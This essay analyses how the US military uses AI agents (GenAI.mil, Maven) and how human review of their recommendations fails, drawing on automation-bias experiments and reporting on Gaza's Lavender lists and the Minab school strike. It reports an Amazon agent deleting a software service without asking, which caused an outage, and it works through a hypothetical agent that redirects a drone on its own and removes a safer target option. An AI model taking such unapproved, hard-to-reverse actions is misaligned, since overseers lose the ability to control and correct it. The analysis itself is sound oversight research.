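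Typical agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, turn images into memos, or analyze financial data. Breaking Defense writes that a person is supposed to review a draft before submitting it, so most of the known uses belong to the "draft" step. Some uses still carry high stakes. Stanley mentions agents that give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict," and an officer could act on a wrong answer before a lawyer saw it.

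Agents in general can also reply to emails or update software. It is unclear how many of those on GenAI.mil are allowed to do such things without asking. The failures that Breaking Defense describes happened outside the military. In the most serious, an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a software service to upgrade it, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage for customers. Amazon could undo the deletion.

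Pentagon officials cite their security authorization and a team that tests AI workflows for safety and reliability. The authorization covers the handling of sensitive data, not the accuracy of an agent's staff estimates. People built about 3,000 agents a day in the first five weeks, so the team could hardly have tested each one.

Staff shortages make the human review less certain, because a team too small to write a report without AI may also be too small to check one properly. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) that the department had lost many good people and that those who remained were under pressure to use the tools. He said one depleted team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress in about a week, and he called the report the team's best in five years. However, Glassman promotes the platform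 and didn't identify the report.

### Whether delegation starts with low-stakes work

GenAI.mil started on unclassified networks, and officials plan to extend its models to secret and top-secret ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it started there because most of the users are on unclassified networks, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). The rollout also partly fits what seems a natural order for a headquarters, which is to delegate reversible, low-stakes, high-volume tasks before harder ones. However, the platform has moved beyond office work. A task force has brought it to the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

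CSET reports that AI took hold in targeting, through Maven, well before it did in ammunition supply, even though mistakes in ammunition supply usually do less harm. Targeting had better data and strong backing from commanders, which seem to have mattered more for adoption than low stakes.

The hypothesis does better if it is about removing approvals instead of introducing AI:

| Task | Cost of a mistake | Can someone undo it? | Highest step supported |
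|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine staff paper | Usually low | Yes, until someone relies on it | Draft |
| Summarizing cables and movements | Sometimes high | Yes, until someone relies on it | Draft |
| Defending the Army's network | An outage or a missed intruder | Often | Probably execute under standing permission |
| Firing artillery through Maven | Possibly deaths | No | Execute after approval |

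Artillery units began using AI early, but a person still approves each strike. The network agents seem to have more freedom, and people can reverse many of their actions. This is only one case. The need for speed explains their freedom at least as well as low stakes do, since an outage on a military network in wartime could be very serious.

A pilot that the Pentagon announced in October 2026 will be a better test. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that AI will help manage how the department classifies and handles sensitive information. The volume of that information is enormous. Setting a classification too low is the more serious error, because an officer can later lower one that is too high, but a disclosure can't be undone if the document gets out. It therefore matters a great deal whether the software only suggests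 a marking or also applies it.

"Reversible" also needs a time limit. An action is reversible in practice only if:

time to notice the mistake + time to correct it < time until the mistake has an effect

Suppose an agent orders the wrong tires, a clerk notices two days later, and cancelling the order takes another day. The mistake does no harm if the truck leaves the depot ten days after the order, but it is a real problem if the truck leaves after two.

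### How a supply decision can limit a strike

Decisions that look routine can affect the use of force. According to an analysis from Fudan University, commercial AI may influence how officers interpret threats, which targets they prioritize and how quickly they review them, even if it does not "pull the trigger". The argument also applies to supply. Croxton reports that Maven now handles logistics, readiness and budget data along with targeting, and that the Pentagon learned from the war with Iran that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions.

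Suppose an agent is allowed to change the loading order of cargo flights to save fuel. It delays a pallet of small guided bombs by a day and sends larger ones first. The next morning, planners at the base have only the larger bombs. For a target beside a clinic, the expected civilian harm is too high, so they either give up the target or ask a higher authority to accept the risk, even though the agent never changed the target list.

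Supply officers have always limited what commanders can do, so this isn't new. But an experienced supply officer who knows about tomorrow's strike will probably call the operations staff before delaying those bombs. To do the same, an agent would need access to the strike plan and a rule requiring it to stop and ask.

### When an agent redirects a drone

Sensors affect the choice of targets more directly, because officers can't choose a target that nobody has found. If an agent like Scale AI's Agentic Alerting were to redirect a drone on its own, for example, it could change which targets officers have to choose from.

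A drone is watching a mountain road. On average, one missile launcher uses the road every five hours, and the drone spots 90% of them, or 0.18 an hour. At 14:00 a sound sensor picks up a possible launcher at a warehouse in a town 20 minutes away. The agent estimates a 30% chance that a launcher is there, so with the same 90% detection rate, an hour of watching there would find 0.27 launchers on average. It has standing permission to move the drone for up to two hours. Because 0.27 is more than 0.18, it sends the drone to the town.

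The agent has compared one hour in each place and ignored the flight time. An hour at the warehouse plus 40 minutes of flying leaves the road unwatched for 100 minutes. The expected loss there is 0.18 × 100/60, or 0.30 launchers, so the move slightly reduces the expected number of launchers found.

Suppose there is a launcher at the warehouse. Analysts confirm it, the staff estimates the harm to people nearby, and the commander has to decide whether to strike in a town. Meanwhile, at 14:40, a second launcher drives along the empty mountain road, where a strike would have endangered far fewer people. Nobody sees it, so nobody nominates it as a target. The commander can still refuse to strike in the town, but the agent has removed the safer option, and nothing on the commander's screen shows this.

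An officer who notices the move at 14:30 can send the drone back, but it will arrive at 14:50, ten minutes too late. The action was therefore irreversible by the time-limit test, even though anyone can reverse the order to the drone.

The error can also compound. Suppose ten launchers use each place in a month, and the drone spends 80% of its time over the town and the rest over the road, seeing everything that passes below. It will find about eight launchers in the town and two on the road. Software that only counts detections will rate the town as four times busier and send the drone there even more often. Dividing each place's detections by the hours spent watching it would correct this.

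Requiring approval for every move can also let a target escape. If the launcher leaves the warehouse at 14:30, a drone that departs at once has ten minutes to find it, but one that waits 15 minutes for approval arrives too late. A commander could let the agent move drones that are on routine patrol but require approval before one leaves a priority area such as the road. The software could also show, next to each new target, which areas went unwatched while the drone was finding it.

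## Experiments on whether people check machine recommendations

Requiring approval before an agent acts prevents mistakes only if the approver can spot them and is willing to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a headquarters, it can lead to rubber-stamping, or approving something without a review that could have changed the outcome. Wartime reports sometimes include how long reviews took but rarely identify which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, so they can count the errors that people miss.

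### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the image hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right.

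People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people in between, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

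*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measures mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test as a comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

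Those percentages understate the risk, because they seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. West Point's training may explain the difference. But the public took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used language models, and cadets may differ from other students in ways the survey didn't measure.

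Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make this error far more common than accepting bad advice. This number is doubtful because the researchers divided by 1,592, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice in the public sample (702 people, five rounds each, with an AI adviser in 45% of rounds, or about 1,580). The reported rate therefore probably includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

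### Simulated strikes

In another experiment, participants had almost no way to check the machine's advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 650 milliseconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember what the mark had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random with the participant's answer, and the participant then made a final identification and decided whether to fire a missile.

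When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The task didn't imitate real targeting, and the participants differed from those in the aircraft test. Still, the difference between the two tests suggests people defer much more when they can't check the advice. An officer who sees a recommended target without the imagery it was based on is in a similar position.

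Israeli military personnel were more skeptical of software. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. More detailed information eliminated the gap.

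This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It is weaker evidence that they check its recommendations well, because they could approve fewer strikes without identifying the wrong ones. For example, an officer who refused 10% of strikes at random would stop only about 10% of the errors.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow advice from a familiar teammate. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. After the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 cadets changed their choice, with nearly equal shares in the robot group (20 of 41) and the human group (10 of 21). When the assistant then gave the opposite advice,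 28 of the 30 changed again.

The cadets faced a dilemma with no correct answer, and the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered it without advice. Still, the cadets seem to have been easy to sway, and a human adviser swayed them just as much as a machine did. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a teammate.

### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Medical experiments provide evidence about professionals working in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases.

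That group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for physicians with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Both groups had good advice on the other three cases, so the loss on the flawed ones was probably closer to 28 points.

Experience offers some protection against following wrong machine recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists who believed that a new AI product was rating mammograms for them. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

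### Why reviewers stop checking

People are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental load, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Time pressure probably has a similar effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more features. Language models may add to the problem, because fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

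Outsiders may not see that reviewers are overloaded. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that overloaded reviewers keep approving, sometimes in batches with little or no examination, while the institution reports the same output as before.

People also become less vigilant when a tool is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

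A reviewer who considers only time may have good reason to stop checking. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). If 2% do, skipping the check saves 27 minutes per draft and loses an average of 12 to errors. Striking the wrong building does far more harm than losing ten hours, so a headquarters should check even when errors are very rare. But the reviewer has to spend the 27 minutes, and most of the harm from a mistake falls on other people.

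Responsibility can also become too diffuse. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a concern that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care. Having several people sign one approval may have a similar effect if each assumes that someone else did the checking. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, cites a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. It cites another in which people showed less of this bias when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions.

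### How six errors in 500 get through

Suppose an agent makes 500 recommendations and ten of them (2%) are wrong. A hurried reviewer who catches 40% of the wrong ones stops four and misses six.

The assumption of 40% may be too high. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites three trials in which researchers planted errors in scientific manuscripts. On average, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors. In one trial, 68% of 203 reviewers didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

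A headquarters could hardly detect the problem from its approval rate. A perfect reviewer approves 98% of the recommendations, the hurried reviewer approves 99.2% if they reject no good ones, and a reviewer who checks nothing approves 100%.

Real reviewers reject some good recommendations. If the hurried reviewer rejected 5% of the 490 good ones, they would make about 25 mistaken rejections and four correct ones. About six out of seven rejections would be wrong, and a reviewer who was repeatedly told this would probably reject fewer recommendations.

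Reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. If extra time raised the share caught from 40% to 80%, only two errors would pass. *Counting the Bandages* measured this effect with a language model that reviewed AI-written drafts. The model caught none of the planted errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup in the source data, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. When people do the reviewing, more time per review adds to the waiting time described by the queue model. At one minute each, 500 reviews take just over eight hours, and at three minutes each they take 25 hours.

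Adding a second hurried reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, because some errors are hard for everyone. With unrelated misses, the second reviewer would stop 40% of the remaining six errors, and 3.6 would pass on average. Suppose instead that five of the ten errors are obvious, so that each reviewer has a 70% chance of catching each one, and five are subtle, with a 10% chance. The first reviewer still stops four on average, but most of the six that remain are subtle, so the second stops only 1.5 and 4.5 would pass.

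A second reviewer who has seen the first approval may also look less carefully. The last row of the table shows the result if this halves the number caught.

| Review | Wrong recommendations that pass, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One hurried reviewer | 6 |
| One reviewer with more time | 2 |
| Two hurried reviewers whose misses are unrelated | 3.6 |
| Two hurried reviewers who find the same errors hard | 4.5 |
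| The same two, but the second has seen the first approval | 5.3 |

The first reviewer may relax too. If each reviewer relied on the other and caught only 20% of errors, 6.4 out of 10 would pass even if their misses were unrelated, compared with 6 for a single reviewer who catches 40%.

Additional reviewers help more when they tend to miss different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which were also the most common failure in MA-Bench. For a target nomination, an imagery analyst and a lawyer working separately might catch more errors than two imagery analysts.

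### Tests of remedies

One remedy is to show people how reliable the advice is. In the aircraft test, the adviser was described as either extensively tested or "still undergoing testing." Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the other, while the public barely distinguished between them. This shows that cadets pay attention to such labels, but not that the labels improve decisions, because the labels in the experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right.

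*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the exact image behind a recommendation, with its date, would probably help an officer more than a paragraph of reasoning.

Reviewers can also commit to their own judgment before seeing the machine's. *AI Watchdog* reports that such methods, called cognitive forcing, have worked more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. However, three of them failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some research found they made automation bias worse. Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer first, but most gave it up when the robot disagreed. An independent judgment may help only if the reviewer has enough evidence to form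 a good one.

The test closest to staff work involved AI-written plans. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants were asked to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some to do both, and some to do neither.

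People prompted to examine the assumptions accepted flawed plans significantly less often than those prompted to consider "what if" questions. In the main comparison, neither group differed significantly from people with no prompt. A further analysis found that the assumptions prompt significantly lowered accuracy. But that analysis also found that people did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have reversed the scoring, in which case the prompt raised accuracy.

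Warnings and training are simpler measures. In the flight simulation with crews, participants did better when researchers had warned them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Short training packages for peer reviewers brought only modest improvements.

A headquarters could also plant errors to keep reviewers alert, though none of these experiments tested that. Adding 25 false recommendations to the 500 would raise the error rate from 2% to 6.7%. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the software would have to remove any that reviewers missed before anyone acted on them. Planted errors could also undermine trust in a good tool. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people who see an AI adviser make a mistake may turn to human advice even if the AI usually does better.

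Slower review for high-stakes cases is also untested here, but a hypothetical case illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the hurried reviewer has 500 minutes and spends four minutes on each of the 50 most serious recommendations, leaving 40 seconds for each of the other 450. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors in the serious cases and 30% in the rest, and errors are equally common in both, the expected number of missed errors falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the serious cases but rises from 6 to 6.5 overall. A headquarters would probably accept that, but the benefit depends on sorting the cases correctly, and a school that the software has labeled as a warehouse may get the 40-second review.

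### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The percentages in these experiments are a poor guide to what a trained staff would do. Most participants worked alone, often with only seconds to decide. Staff officers can request new imagery or call another directorate, and they may be responsible for the result, so they could catch more of the machine's errors.

Other differences suggest the opposite. The AI was wrong in half of the altered group's cases in the physicians' trial and in 12 of 40 later mammograms. If real errors are much rarer, reviewers will probably be less alert than the participants were. Kahn and colleagues also note that their test couldn't measure errors that occur when people fail to act because software raised no alarm. They add that a headquarters could cause errors if its procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, a problem that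 choosing skeptical officers would not fix.

None of these experiments had a headquarters staff review an AI-written campaign plan. Reviewing such a plan probably resembles peer review more than identifying aircraft, because the reviewer has to follow a long argument and notice what is missing. Peer reviewers, who are also experts in their field, missed at least two-thirds of the planted errors on average.

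## Reports of how approval steps worked in Gaza and Iran

Reports from Gaza and Iran describe officers who have approved real strikes, unlike most people in the experiments on human review. The reports rely mostly on anonymous officials, and neither the Israeli nor the US military has published the records that would confirm them.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The Israeli military has used at least two systems to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

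The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval." Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because a woman's name probably meant the software had made a mistake.

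If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people with no real link to Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the software tended to confuse militants with police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or had once used a militant's phone. Many of these people would have been men, so checking the target's sex would have stopped few of the errors.

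The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes the military's statement that its systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process." The two sides disagree about what Lavender does, but they may disagree less about the review, because officers could complete the required independent examination in 20 seconds.

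The military was more open about the Gospel. In 2023 it wrote on its website that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That goal is reasonable for the software, but the match rate is a poor measure of reviewers' work because they could achieve a complete match by agreeing with every recommendation.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. Abraham's sources had described a similar limit for strikes on junior militants. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But the 20-second review time and the 10% error rate still depend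 on Abraham's sources.

The account is also somewhat inconsistent with *Black Box Warfare*, which describes Israeli personnel as reluctant to rely on an algorithm. One possible explanation is that an order to adopt the list mattered more than an officer's private doubts.

### The strike on the Minab school

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first morning of Operation Epic Fury, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Saturday is a school day in Iran. US officials put the start of the air campaign at 9:45 local time, and school staff began calling parents at around 10:00, according to *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. The provincial governor said the missile struck at 10:45, when many children were still waiting for their parents.

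The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, inside the same outer wall. The building was once part of the base, but Iran fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) finds that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, but AP could not establish how many hit the school.

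The most reliable death toll comes from Airwars, which spent months identifying victims from public information. It named 157 of the dead, including 26 school staff and 123 children, none older than 13. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. A July letter to Hegseth and Admiral Cooper, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of a higher toll of at least 175. The senators write that, if that number is right, no incident involving the US military has killed or injured as many civilians since 1991.

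The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us." In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible.

The investigator submitted a first report to Central Command in April, according to members of Congress. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

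### How the school stayed on the target list

No published document sets out who approved the strike. Press reports describe several points at which someone could have caught the error:

| Point in the process | What the reports describe | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site, using a tool with no link to the official target database | Who, if anyone, read the note |
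| Later reviews | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database | Which images they looked at |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Doctrine makes it optional | Whether Central Command asked for it |
| Warnings about old data | Senior commanders received warnings and went ahead | Who decided, and for how many targets |
| Last check, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Reviewers normally confirm each target again | Whether anyone compared old and new images |

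The first three rows come from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. That is evidence of normal practice, but it doesn't establish whether vetting was skipped this time.

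The reports also differ on how the building was labeled on the target list. The Los Angeles Times describes a naval facility, while one source told The Washington Post (2026) that it was listed as a factory. Either label would have made the building look like a legitimate target to an approver who saw nothing else.

The information was not hard to find. The school had a public website for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Satellite images from 2016 showed the fence and a separate entrance.

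### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's reporting in July described a decision by commanders as well as a missing piece of data. Three sources said senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted," as Common Dreams recounts. The alerts were part of the software that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency," because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

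This was close to the opposite of automation bias. The software correctly warned that the records were old, and people overrode it.

The warnings don't show that anyone knew about the school. A warning that a record is old is a reason to check it, and the 2019 note could have shown commanders what was wrong. If most of the list carried the same warning, which seems possible given the age of the data, the one on this building would not have stood out. The commanders may have accepted a general risk that some records were wrong without knowing which.

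Even so, a general risk can be a reason to wait. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence failed the law of war's requirement to take all feasible precautions. Whether more checking was feasible depends partly on how many targets there were and how long each check would have taken.

Hegseth had also sharply cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which ended the center's work on updating no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the center, told the Associated Press that the lists were already known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. The cuts made a correction less likely, but they can't explain why the school was missing in the first place.

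### Whether AI contributed

It is unknown whether an AI model suggested the school building, gave it a priority or proposed a weapon for it. Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post what role AI had played. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether or how the US military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

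*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the best case that AI was not to blame. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades. People missed the new walls in the satellite images and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. This fits the evidence about the 2019 note, which predates the use of language models in targeting.

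Albergotti also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, which is harder to accept. Software that compared an old image with a new one might well have flagged the fence, but according to his sources, reviewers would normally request such a comparison only after noticing an anomaly, so without one they would probably not have run it.

Other evidence suggests AI may have played a less direct part. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A former senior defense official said analysts build target databases on Maven, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. If both accounts are right, the school's record may have passed through Maven, though this wouldn't mean a model chose the school as a target.

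Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not cause. If a staff without AI could have prepared 400 strikes for the first day instead of 1,000, the headquarters of a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz would probably still have been among them. But a minor building at the edge of the compound might have waited a week, and someone might have looked at it again. Testing this would require Maven's ranking of the targets and the list planners would have used without it.

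### How many minutes a reviewer has

More targets leave less time to review each one. As an illustration, suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, giving them 14,400 minutes in total. At 340 targets a day, the average for the campaign's first 38 days, they would have about 42 minutes per target. At 1,000 targets, the number struck on the first day, they would have about 14 minutes.

Several things would change these numbers:

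- **Vetting before the war.** If analysts had already vetted 900 of the 1,000 targets and nobody checked those again, the other 100 could get 144 minutes each.
- **Rejected candidates.** If reviewers turn down one candidate for each one they approve, they have to examine 2,000 to pass 1,000, which halves the time to about seven minutes.
- **Two approvals.** If two of the reviewers have to check every target separately, each also gets about seven minutes.
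- **Specialists.** If only two of the 20 are lawyers and one of them must see every target, the legal review gets 1.4 minutes.
- **The kind of target.** An airfield with 30 buildings takes longer to check than one launcher in a desert.

Vetting before the war probably matters most for Minab, since the compound was a fixed site that analysts had known for years. The staff therefore had weeks or months before the first strike. If rechecking a record took half an hour, the same 20 people could have rechecked 1,000 targets in about two days. A real recheck could take much longer, especially if it needed new imagery or an answer from another agency, but the staff could have started with the first day's targets.

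More time would also have helped little without newer information. An officer who spent 42 minutes studying a seven-year-old record of a naval facility might have approved the target with more confidence, whereas checking a current map could have taken one minute.

In Gaza, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts at 20 seconds per name could get through 43,200 names in one day, more than the 37,000 on Lavender's whole list. If they had spread the list over 30 days, they would have had almost 12 minutes for each name. The actual number of reviewers is unknown, and a proper investigation of one person could take hours. Still, if the 20-second figure is accurate, the length of the list may not have been the main reason the reviews were so short. The army had apparently decided that a name from Lavender needed very little checking.

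### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. Their warning applies to systems like Maven, in which a person approves each strike, as well as to weapons that choose their own targets.

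Officials have mostly answered the narrower question of whether a person makes the final decision. Trump told Time magazine in April that he "wouldn't allow AI to do it," according to *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026). Later that month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth at a hearing that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make final targeting decisions. The Pentagon has said it doesn't want to eliminate human oversight of attacks.

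Representative Rob Wittman said there is "never a situation where a human's not in the loop" when forces use a weapon, but Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. Rogers added that he wasn't seeking that detail because his "plate is full already," as NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports.

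Even if Wittman is right about every strike in the campaign, the approval process could still have failed at Minab. By all accounts, commanders approved the strikes there. Neither Trump's statement nor Wittman's addresses the witnesses' claim, which is about whether an approver has enough time and information to refuse a strike.

### Bad data, bad rules or weak review

Several news organizations agree on the main facts about Minab, but they may have spoken to some of the same people. Their sources also have reasons to blame one another. A commander looks better if the intelligence agency supplied bad data, the agency looks better if the commander ignored a warning, and supporters of military AI would prefer the mistake to be human. The accounts are most convincing where they agree despite these interests, as they do on the age of the data.

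Official statements are weak evidence against these reports. Trump's doubts about US responsibility conflict with what his officials have told reporters, and the Israeli reply on Lavender included no data on review times.

The Pentagon has also left out a step that could have produced better evidence. Analysts normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but CNN's sources objected that both could have gone ahead at once. They also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers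 see what investigators learned in interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it.

Without those records, outsiders can't tell how much each possible cause contributed:

| Possible cause | Gaza | Minab | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Software reportedly confused militants with relatives and police | The database still listed a military site | The target's file as the approver saw it, with the date of each source |
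| Bad rules | Officers could reportedly adopt names without seeing the evidence | Vetting was optional, and commanders could bypass warnings | The orders in force that day |
| Weak review | One officer reported about 20 seconds per name | Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record | How long each reviewer had the file open, and how often reviewers refused |

The causes also overlap. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* describes a similar overlap between human error and AI, since a targeting system shapes what its user sees. If a reviewer approves a target because the screen shows only an old label, the failure could count as bad data, poor screen design or a careless review.

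The Pentagon could separate some of these causes with an experiment. It could mix the school's file, as it stood on 27 February, with files on real military sites and give them to experienced officers who don't know the case. Some would have 14 minutes for each file and others two hours. Some would also get the 2019 note or a recent image. If nearly everyone with only the old file approved the strike, even with two hours, better data would matter more than slower review. If those with two hours looked for a newer image and found the school, lack of time would be a more likely cause.

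## Security approval, classification and separate databases as limits

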